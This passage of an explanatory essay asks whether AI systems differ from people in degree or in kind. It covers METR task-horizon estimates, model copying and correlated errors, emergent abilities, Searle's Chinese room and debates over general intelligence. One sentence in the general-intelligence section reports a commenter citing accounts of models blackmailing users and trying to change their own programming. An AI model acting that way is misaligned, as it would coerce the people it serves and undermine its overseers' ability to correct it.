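People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. A constant failure rate would halve their success every hour and a half, leaving only 0.4% at 12 hours, rather than the 6.25% Ord gave. Some of the difference may come from mixing the results of stronger and weaker people, as Ord acknowledged.

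The model fitted agents only roughly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons across the AI models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 fitted much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon.

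### Why was the gap so wide?

Some of this gap may be noise. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the true value were at the bottom of that range, Ord's model would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, close to the one METR reported. Both horizons also come from the same fitted curve, so they are not separate measurements. If an agent unexpectedly solves a few very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even though the agent did no worse on short tasks. In March 2026, METR corrected an error that had made all its curves slightly too flat, shortening 80% horizons and lengthening the 50% horizons of strong models (METR, 2026).

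Another possibility is that the failure rate falls during a task, perhaps because the early steps are the riskiest. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after the researcher Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible formula:

p(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for people. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 15% as long as the 50% horizon, which is closer to what METR found for Opus 4.5. Matching METR's ratio of one tenth would require a k of about 0.48, but Hamilton's estimate for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other models, and Ord said the discrepancy puzzled him.

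Tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty, and this alone can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. Its overall chance of success at length t, in hours, is the average of the two:

p(t) = ½ × 2^(−t) + ½ × 2^(−t/100)

The 50% horizon comes out at 4.9 hours and the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes, or 15% as long. The failure rate is constant within each task, but the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes at longer lengths.

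There is good evidence that difficulty varies this much. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) built such variation into a statistical model and got an 80% horizon of about 5 minutes for what was apparently Opus 4.5. METR's own figure by then was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR replied that his similar model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty. So variation in difficulty probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

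Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the usual curves cannot be used to determine whether failure rates fall within a task, because a mixture of constant rates can produce the same curve. Using repeated attempts at each task, which contain more information, Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For several of the strongest models, there was evidence of a rising rate, as we would expect if errors compound. This result depends on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data, and on METR's newer suite it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had actually timed. AI assistants did much of the mathematics in the preprint, though Zhao checked it.

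If an agent's failures occur at random, a user's only protection is to keep tasks short or check the work along the way. If they come mainly from certain hard tasks, a user who learned to recognise those could trust the agent with much longer tasks of other kinds.

### Many workers from one training run

It takes about two decades to raise and educate an engineer, and the next engineer takes just as long. Training a large language model is slow and expensive too, but the result is a file. Anyone with the file can run as many copies as the available chips allow, each with all the knowledge of the original. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had roughly 30,000 agents running at once. If they all ran day and night, they would work as many hours a week as 126,000 people with 40-hour jobs, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of a person's.

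Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) lists copying alongside faster hardware, the ability to rewrite one's own algorithms, the direct transfer of skills between minds, and closer cooperation between copies that share goals. A group with these advantages could amount to what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Present language models have only some of them. Copies of one model can exchange the small sets of added weights that low-rank adaptation produces, but nobody can extract the ability to play chess from one network and insert it into another of a different design. Copies with different instructions can also work against each other.

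Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods used to train neural networks, has emphasised that copies can also learn together. Suppose n copies start with the same weights, w, and each reads different text. Each copy works out how its own text would change the weights, a list of numbers called a gradient, g. The training program averages the n lists and makes the same change to every copy:

w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

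The small number η sets the size of the change. After each step, every copy has learned from what all the others read. Hinton compares this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. Real people have to put what they know into words, and the listener has to rebuild it in a brain with different connections.

A single update to a model with 70 billion weights, at one byte each, contains 560 billion bits. At the typist's 10 bits a second, a person would need nearly 1,800 years to pass that on. Much of the update is redundant, though, and no single fact needs close to that many bits.

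This sort of pooling normally happens during training, not while agents are at work, so what one of 30,000 agents discovers does not automatically reach the others. Copies that have learned different things separately may also be hard to merge. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and should return the input unchanged. Weights of 1 and 1 work, and so do −1 and −1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0 and 0, so the merged network always outputs 0. Averaging tends to work better for copies that have not moved far from the same starting point.

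### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand experts

Asking several experts helps because they make different mistakes. Suppose n advisers each estimate a quantity, with errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two correlate at ρ. Their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent advisers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A thousand advisers are equivalent to a thousand independent ones if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, but to only about 3.3 if ρ is 0.3. At that correlation, even a million advisers would be equivalent to about 3.3.

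Copies of one model share their weights, so they are likely to share their blind spots. Nguyen and Fithian examined METR's repeated runs of the same AI system on the same task and found that 83% of these sets of runs ended in all successes or all failures. The expected figure would be about 60% if each run were independent and the chance of success depended only on the system and the length of the task.

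Retrying helps an agent much less when it keeps failing the same tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5 solved about a third of the tasks on every run, failed another third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent with this pattern solves the mixed tasks half the time, it has an even chance on a task picked at random. Ten independent attempts at even odds would almost certainly include a success, but this agent would solve only about 67% of the tasks in ten attempts because it would keep failing the same third. METR ran each task only about six times, so it cannot rule out that GPT-5 would eventually solve a few of the tasks it failed on every run.

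Using models from different companies helps less than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. Errors were more correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right, so good models are more likely to choose them. Even so, shared errors make one model less reliable as a check on another.

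People share errors too. Doctors who trained on the same textbook may all miss the same rare disease. But they have also seen different patients, so one may remember a case the others never saw. A developer can give copies of a model different instructions, tools or documents. This might make their errors less correlated, but it wouldn't remove the blind spots in the weights.

One clear benefit of identical copies is that when developers fix a fault in a model, they can replace every copy, while a hospital has to retrain its doctors one by one.

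### Are these differences of degree?

Stamina looks like a difference of degree. Some people can concentrate for longer than others, and a machine that can watch a dial for a year has more of the same ability. The reason may be different, since the machine doesn't need sleep, but that hardly matters to an employer who wants the dial watched.

Copying is harder to place on a scale. People spread knowledge by teaching and writing, but only slowly and in part, and even identical twins have to learn French separately. Developers can copy a language model exactly, restore it to an earlier state, and sometimes merge what two versions have learned. Nobody can do any of this with a person, so by Adler's definition these are differences in kind.

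They are not obviously differences in intelligence, though. A copy answering a question is no cleverer because other copies exist. Hinton attributes this difference in copying to digital hardware, which keeps a program separate from any particular machine, whereas the strengths of a brain's connections are useful only to that brain. If engineers could scan a human brain and run it on a computer, they could copy that mind too, and it would still think like a human being. A machine built from slightly differing analogue parts might think much as a language model does, yet be impossible to copy exactly.

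Copying complicates any attempt to rank people and machines, because "the machine" could mean one copy working for an hour or 30,000 copies working for a week. A lawyer might judge a difficult contract better than one copy, but 30,000 copies could read every contract her firm has ever signed before she finished the first.

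## Can a difference in amount become a difference in kind?

Thirty thousand copies of a language model differ from one copy only in number, but a large enough collection can behave in a new way. The classic account comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and work out how large collections of particles behave. For example, physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, 30 years before they explained it.

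One of his examples shows how a steady change can end in a difference that looks absolute. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen slips through the base and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had measured any flipping in phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, and sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. Someone who compared only ammonia with sugar would think ammonia had a capacity that sugar lacked.

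Changes such as freezing are more abrupt, but Anderson points out that they are perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Voting shows how size can make a change sharper. Suppose each member of a group has a 49% chance of voting yes, and something raises this to 51%. If 101 people vote independently, the chance of a yes majority rises from about 42% to 58%. With 10,001 people, it rises from about 2% to 98%. Unlike these voters, particles in a freezing liquid influence one another, but the change still gets sharper as the number of particles grows.

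In Adler's terms these are threshold differences, because the amount and motion of the same particles explain them. He called such differences superficial, which makes them sound unimportant or easy to foresee, but superconductivity was important and hard to foresee. Anderson thought his physics might have no useful parallel in biology or culture. His essay ends with Fitzgerald saying that the rich are different from us and Hemingway replying, "Yes, they have more money." A defender of the degree view could similarly reply that people have more neurons than apes.

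### Is there a break between human and animal minds?

In *Darwin's mistake*, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the continuity between human and animal bodies hides a break between their minds. Animals and people both notice relations, such as that two shapes match, but Penn and his colleagues claim that only people can reason systematically about relations between relations. A pre-school child, for example, understands that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although the two pairs look nothing alike.

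Some of their best evidence comes from a 2001 experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues with two baboons and two people. The sample was an array of 16 icons, either all alike or all different, and the right choice was a new array with the same pattern. Both species learned the task. When the researchers then cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons matched, but performed at chance when the icons differed.

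Penn and colleagues infer that the baboons judged how much variety they saw. Entropy, a standard measure of variety, is 0 bits for any number of identical icons and log₂ n bits for n different ones. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4 bits, which is easy to tell from 0, but two have only 1 bit, which is harder. The people apparently judged by category instead, treating the icons as either the same or not.

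Two baboons are a very small sample, but the psychologist Edward Wasserman and his colleagues found that pigeons also have more trouble with two items than with 16. In *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008), Wasserman nevertheless suggested that animals might show more advanced relational thought if researchers gave them the experiences that prepare children for it.

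Penn and colleagues doubt that language alone explains the break between human and animal minds. They describe a man who could not produce or understand sentences after brain damage, but who still managed his family's finances and passed tests of reasoning about causes and other people's beliefs. Conversely, no animal has mastered grammar, despite decades of efforts to teach animals to use symbols.

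Their break is less radical than it sounds. They accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps, and they say minds differ in how closely they approximate a physical symbol system. Such a system builds thoughts from separate symbols and keeps track of the role each plays, so that "loves" means the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Animals approximate some features of this system but not others. Such a break could still be a threshold difference.

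The 2008 reply *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (traits found only in our lineage) attributes the apparent break to the extinction of all our closest relatives. This is Adler's case of the mouse and the elephant, with every animal of intermediate size missing.

### A larger primate brain

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed a way to count neurons by turning brain tissue into a liquid and counting the cell nuclei in it. In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), she reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. She predicts 28 billion for a chimpanzee and 33 billion for a gorilla. A rodent brain as heavy as ours would have only 12 billion, because rodent brains with more neurons also have larger ones.

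Herculano-Houzel and a colleague used the same rule to fill in some of the missing cases. From the sizes of fossil skulls, they estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its near relatives, 62 billion for *Homo erectus* and 76 to 90 billion for later humans such as Neanderthals. These estimates assume that extinct species followed the rule, so they can't be used to confirm it, but the skulls do show that some extinct species had brains between an ape's and ours in size.

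It is harder to say which amount matters. Herculano-Houzel expected people to have more neurons than any other animal, but in 2014 she, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human figure (*The elephant brain in numbers*). Nearly all of these are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the number in the elephant's cortex at 5.6 billion. People have roughly 17 billion neurons in the cortex, about a fifth of their total. But counting only the cortex doesn't put people first either, since Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons there.

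Organisation may therefore matter as well as number. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. A study described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) found no such expansion in the prefrontal cortex's share of neurons. Both results could be true, because a region can take up more space without holding a larger share of the neurons. Neither result shows how the neurons are connected.

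### Could a few more items in memory be enough?

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, propose how an increase in capacity could produce new abilities. They think people inherited a larger general capacity to store information and share it between memory, attention and learning. A small increase can then make a whole class of patterns detectable. For example, a learner must remember four items to see that ABAB repeats a unit. Using a computer model, the researchers looked for programs shorter than the sequences those programs produce, since a shorter program means the sequence has a pattern. Sequences of fewer than four or five items generally had no such program, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them.

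People learn simple rules much faster than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to pick the odd one out of three objects with 90% accuracy, while children aged three to five needed 203 on average. In another study, a child and a bonobo had similar language training from the age of three months. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15.

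But a threshold of four items does not neatly separate humans from other primates. Baboons perform above chance at remembering sequences of four locations, and chimpanzees with a year of practice have come within the human range at recalling where five numerals flashed on a screen. So the capacity that matters must be something other than the number of items held briefly in mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi do include other capacities, such as learning speed and self-control, but their theory is hard to refute because, as they admit, overall capacity is hard to measure directly.

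The baboon experiment also seems to count against their view, because the baboons did worse with two icons than with 16, even though two are easier to remember. They could reply that comparing two pairs of icons requires holding four things in mind in their proper places, and that an animal unable to do this falls back on judging variety. A task that involved a relation between relations but hardly any memory would test this reply, but it may be impossible to design because such a relation connects at least two pairs.

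Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem from computer science. A program whose working memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of its input, can recognise only patterns that need a fixed number of memory states. It cannot check, for example, that a row of a's of any length is followed by equally many b's. This is a proven case of a difference in amount making a difference in kind. However, the theorem concerns how fast memory grows with the input, and a child and an ape both have brains of roughly fixed size, so it does not show that such a threshold separates humans from apes.

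### What culture adds

Many researchers think culture accounts for most of the difference between human intelligence and that of other animals. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) describes the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's view that human brilliance comes from sharing information within communities and across generations. Penn and colleagues quote a stronger claim by the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Hannes Rakoczy, that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) raises the possibility that external symbol systems produce the break between human and nonhuman minds.

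Culture clearly explains a lot, since people 100,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours but none of them could write or do algebra. A small improvement in teaching can also have a large effect over time, just as forgetting slightly less can for a system that learns one fact after another. If a group invents one technique per generation and passes on half of its older ones each time, it ends up with about two techniques. If it passes on 99%, it ends up with about 100.

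But apes that people raise and teach for years do not become human, so something about the human brain must have made culture on this scale possible. It may have been a modest change that culture then magnified, which Cantlon and Piantadosi consider compatible with their theory. *Uniquely Human Cognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, mentions another possibility, that every human trait exists in some other species and only the combination is unique.

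### Did language models gain abilities suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues applied Anderson's idea to language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they listed dozens of examples. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on three-digit addition, and the score began to climb steeply at about 13 billion weights.

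Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right independently with probability p, the chance of a perfect answer is p¹⁰. When p is 50%, that chance is about 0.1%, which looks like a complete lack of ability. Raising p from 90% to 99% lifts it from about 35% to 90%. So as p improves steadily, the chance of a perfect answer stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

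Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the apparent sudden gains in ability they examined on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two scores that give no partial credit. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved smoothly. They also made image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough score. Wei and colleagues had themselves noticed that the probability models assigned to right answers was rising before their scores began to rise.

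Current models do such sums easily, but researchers still dispute how the ability arrived. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that scores on some tests stayed no better than guessing until the model's error in predicting text fell below a certain value, even when the scoring gave partial credit. This suggests that scoring does not explain every jump. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that extra training on a task made the jump appear in weaker models. Those models had apparently been closer to the ability than their scores suggested.

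Averages can also hide sudden changes. Suppose a network gains 1,000 skills as it grows, each all at once but at a different network size. Its average score will rise almost smoothly. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models' smooth improvement with size might arise in this way. So a smooth rise in the average is not good evidence that each skill improves smoothly.

### Thresholds in what a machine is good for

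Scoring without partial credit is sometimes appropriate. If a model copies a ten-digit account number with one wrong digit, the payment fails or goes to a stranger. The jump from 35% to 90% is therefore real for the user, even though nothing sudden happened inside the model.

A threshold can also depend on how people use the answers. Suppose a job takes someone 20 minutes, and checking a machine's attempt takes 5. If the machine succeeds with probability p and the person redoes its failures, the average time is 5 + 20(1 − p) minutes. Using the machine saves time only if p is above 25%, so an improvement from 20% to 30% makes it worth using. But the threshold falls if checking gets quicker, and it differs from job to job, so a smooth improvement may bring many small changes in use rather than one large one. Because the threshold depends on the task and the user as well as the machine, crossing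 it is weak evidence that the machine's intelligence has changed in kind.

### Abrupt changes during training

Some changes inside networks are abrupt on any ordinary measure of performance. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained a small network on part of a table of clock-style arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum. The network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but still failed on the rest of the table after tens of thousands of steps. Much later, it got almost all of the remaining entries right too. The researchers called this grokking.

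Neel Nanda and colleagues looked inside a similar network in 2023. It had learned to treat numbers as rotations and add the angles, a method that works for every entry in the table. This method is quite different from memorisation, but the parts that carried it out formed gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. The score jumped only after those answers faded.

Language models go through a faster change early in training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that components called induction heads form within a short period. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Dursley" after the next "Mrs". As these components form, the model suddenly gets better at using earlier text to predict later text. The change appears in the prediction penalty, which varies continuously, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have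 created it.

### Threshold or missing ingredient?

The evidence from evolution mostly supports a threshold. Animals succeed at simple versions of many human tasks, the number of neurons in the human brain fits the pattern for primates, and our extinct relatives had brains of intermediate size. The jumps in language models also support a threshold, except those produced only by the scoring method. The baboons' reliance on variety is the best evidence here of a difference in method, but it does not establish a radical difference, because a creature just below a threshold would also need a substitute for the ability it lacked.

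To establish a radical difference, someone has to show that a system could never gain the missing ability by having more of what it already has. For example, no number of AND and OR gates can be combined to make a NOT gate. Nobody has shown anything similar for apes or language models.

Even with a proof, it can be unclear what counts as more of the same. Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in networks with a single layer, because these heads depend on one layer using the results of another. Clayton Sanford and colleagues proved in 2024 that a one-layer network must be exponentially larger than a two-layer network to do an induction head's job. A second layer is one more of the same part, but it allows a method that a single layer can't use. Penn and colleagues think human evolution added something like that second layer, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think it widened what was already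 there, and counting neurons can't settle their disagreement.

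## Do people have anything that greater capability would not give a machine?

Several philosophers and scientists think people have something that no increase in capability would give a machine, such as understanding, a living body, a single point of view or a place in a society. Some of these proposals imply that machines will fail at particular tasks, so machines' record up to late 2026 can count against them. Others would apply even to a machine that never failed at anything.

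### Searle's room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back. His answers look exactly like a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word of them. A computer running those rules as a program would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

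Searle accepted that understanding comes in degrees. He understood English fully, French less well and German less well still. But he said that he understood no Chinese at all, and that his car, his adding machine and any programmed computer understood nothing. In Adler's terms, the difference between some understanding and none is a difference in kind. Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine, but he held that the brain has causal powers that a program alone does not have.

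The most common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a better version, the virtual mind reply. Suppose the people outside the room ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be about Searle. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a second mind with its own beliefs and memories, so Searle can't infer from his own failure to understand Chinese that nothing in the room understands it. But the reply gives no reason to think that the second mind exists.

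The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle's Chinese room argument to that of a man who waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot be an electromagnetic wave. He sees none because he waves the magnet far too slowly. Searle's thought experiment may mislead us in the same way. Working through a 70-billion-weight model by hand would take thousands of years per token, so nobody has the experience to judge what such a process could produce.

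Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* claims that language models have fatally undermined Searle's argument. Their success at conversation alone cannot have done this, because Searle assumed from the start that the machine could converse perfectly, and his argument does not predict that a machine will fail at anything.

### Learning from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020) predict in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker uses it to communicate, which concerns something outside language. They define understanding as working out i from e. Since the training text contains only the e's, they think a model has no way to learn the pairs.

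They illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. The octopus gets by in small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it can only send vague praise. When a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never learned what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

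Text shows how words relate to one another without tying them to things. Similarly, someone who knew the distance between every pair of towns in a country could draw an accurate map but could not tell which way was north, or whether the map was a mirror image. If they then learned the true positions of just three towns that were not in a line, they could work out the positions of all the others. A little contact with the world might likewise greatly help a system that has already learned how words relate.

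Bender and Koller say that photographs paired with text could teach a model some meaning, to the extent that the pairs reveal what speakers intend. Searle would disagree, because a camera's output would reach the man in his Chinese room as more symbols to look up. Many leading models now learn from images as well as text, and developers also train them on whether their answers are right, so Bender and Koller's argument as stated, which concerns models trained only on text, no longer covers them.

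The argument in "Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) applied to GPT-2, a 2019 model that learned only from text. None of GPT-2's five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals" gave eight, and the paper argued that such problems were beyond "any pure LM", meaning any language model trained on text alone. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict text, and its largest version got most three-digit additions right that same year. GPT-2's advice to someone being chased by a bear included punching it with a stick and running to the store. Chatbots now give sensible answers to such questions.

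*To Dissect an Octopus* defends the argument by calling the octopus scenarios illustrative, not diagnostic. Bender and Koller had used a similar defence. They noted that some systems were learning to translate between two languages from text in each, without matched translations. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but suggested that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who says this about every task a machine masters has given up the prediction and adopted a view like Searle's, which no machine's performance can test.

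### Bodies and social life

Hubert Dreyfus, who began publishing criticisms of AI in 1965, argued that formal rules for handling symbols could not capture the intuition and unspoken background knowledge that people rely on. The philosopher Jean-François Lyotard drew on Dreyfus when he wrote that people can tell what matters "without doing exhaustive inventories of data" (quoted in Olivier, 2017, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and being human*). For instance, a cook who smells burning goes straight to the stove without first considering whether the curtains are relevant.

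This was a good objection to programs in which people tried to write knowledge down as rules. Neural networks learn from examples instead, and what they learn can look much like intuition. In a comment at Daily Nous, the philosopher Cameron Buckner points to an experiment with the Go program AlphaGo. Its developers turned off the part that looks ahead, so it chose moves by pattern recognition alone, and it still played as well as a skilled human.

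Dreyfus also thought that human intelligence depends on having a body and living in a world that matters to us. He wanted AI researchers to build on this idea, which suggests that he objected to their approach more than to machines as such. Olivier goes further and argues that care and desire in the face of death are what is truly human, and that "no machine can simulate" them. But a chatbot can easily write a moving letter of condolence. Olivier's claim is more plausible if it means that a machine cannot actually care, but then the quality of the letter is not evidence for or against it.

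The computer scientist Mitchell calls it a fallacy that intelligence is all in the brain. She argues that thinking depends on the body, the emotions and dealings with other people, so engineers cannot assume that they can build the thinking part alone. Research on children gives this some support. Bender and Koller cite a study in which toddlers learned a word from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. In another study, infants learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart from a live speaker but not from television.

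If physical and social skills cannot be separated from the rest, a machine that learned mostly from text should be poor at both. This prediction has held up fairly well for perception. GPT-5 did much worse at the box search when it had to read the boxes from an image, and METR found much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight. The prediction has held up less well for conversation. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a 2025 Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual people for human. Passing for human in a chat takes far less social skill than raising a child or settling a quarrel, but it takes some, and GPT-4.5 learned it without having a body or a childhood.

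### The case that human-level intelligence has arrived

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, argued in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They do not require it to work as a brain does, or to be perfect or good at everything, since no person is.

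Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they use for general intelligence. The first is ordinary literacy and conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning an olympiad gold medal or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the best models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

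They reject the idea that intelligence needs a body. They say people would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and also a brain kept alive in a vat. They add that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that this did not make him less intelligent.

Hawking is a weak example because he grew up with a working body and fell ill only as a young man. His case shows that someone can stay intelligent with very little movement, but not that anyone could become intelligent that way. The alien doesn't help much either, since most of us would assume it had evolved and grown up somewhere. Language models are a better test of whether a mind needs a body to develop, but whether they have minds is the question in dispute.

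In the comments at Daily Nous, Daniel Story argued that the article is inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for bodily skills as a bias in favour of humans. The inconsistency would disappear if controlling a body were not a cognitive task, but Story thinks it is, and the article would need an argument to exclude it.

Will Conner suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. Chen and colleagues accept that language models do not set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even if it answered only when asked. Conner thought this argument far too quick. His proposal can in principle be tested, but only if people can agree on what counts as a machine's own goal. When another commenter mentioned reports of models blackmailing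 users and trying to change their own programming, a third replied that the models had only produced the kind of text people had asked for.

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objected that a huge look-up table could produce the right answers without being at all intelligent. He says that when we judge a person to be intelligent, we rely on both their answers and what we know about where those answers came from. Similarly, a shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not in a town where many people make convincing fakes. Maudlin said that no performance would persuade him that a machine was intelligent. This is a fair point about the definition of intelligence, but it does not show that language models resemble the table. Research on the models' inner workings suggests that they are unlike both the table and us.

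The dispute is partly about words. Chen and colleagues say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. By Chollet's definition, the faster learner would be more intelligent. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues' article slips from "general intelligence" to the term "AGI", and doubts that it asks the right question. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran thinks people are clearly more general than thermostats, but that some animals and some AI systems are general in ways so different from ours that neither they nor we are "more general". His view fits the evidence better than a simple verdict that machines have or have not reached general intelligence.

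### Are people intelligent only together?

An article published the same month in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, raised a different objection. It argued that human intelligence is collective, because no scientist works alone and groups can outperform even their most capable members when they combine different perspectives. AI systems "do not cooperate, negotiate meaning, form social bonds", so the article called measuring a machine against one person a category error.

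This comparison sets one machine against billions of people, and no single person matches all of humanity either. Models also draw on the human collective, since they learn from what people have written. The claim that they cannot take part in joint work looks less plausible now. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, an AI system reviews most of the proposed changes to the code. That does not settle whether such a system forms bonds with its colleagues or can answer for its mistakes.

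The article is more convincing about diversity. It says about 80% of online content is in ten of the world's more than 7,000 languages, so models learn from a narrow range of human life. Running more copies of a model would not widen that range. But developers could train more varied models, so this is a difference of degree.

### One point of view

Crane argues that having a mind partly means being an organism with a single point of view. In Arnold's interview, he agrees that a model's design seems incompatible with having one perspective, because hundreds of thousands of people may be using the same model at once and it writes from all sorts of perspectives. He also agrees that if one person produced all that text, we would think that person had suffered some kind of breakdown.

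A model's weights may well have no point of view, but a single conversation might. The virtual mind reply allows for this. One program could answer Chinese questions as one character and Korean questions as another, each with memories the other lacked, and we would not expect them to agree. A developer could also give one copy of a model one body and one continuous memory. Crane could still object that it was not an organism, but he could no longer argue from the number of users.

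*When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole* (2024) questions whether the number of minds must always be a whole number. It discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's mockery of the idea that selves are "brain-pearls", separate objects that anyone could count. If Dennett was right, a system could have something between one point of view and several. Neither Crane's argument nor Searle's implies that a machine will fail at any task.

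### Would a more capable machine matter more?

Arguments that don't imply a machine would fail at any task can still matter for ethics, because what we owe to a machine may depend on whether it experiences anything. Capability is a poor guide to what we owe. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a newborn baby, but nobody thinks the calculator deserves more protection. Most people also don't think a brilliant physicist has a greater right to life than someone who cannot read. Many moral views base an individual's claim on something other than capability, such as the ability to suffer. On those views, a difference of degree in ability would not justify the mistreatment that Adler feared.

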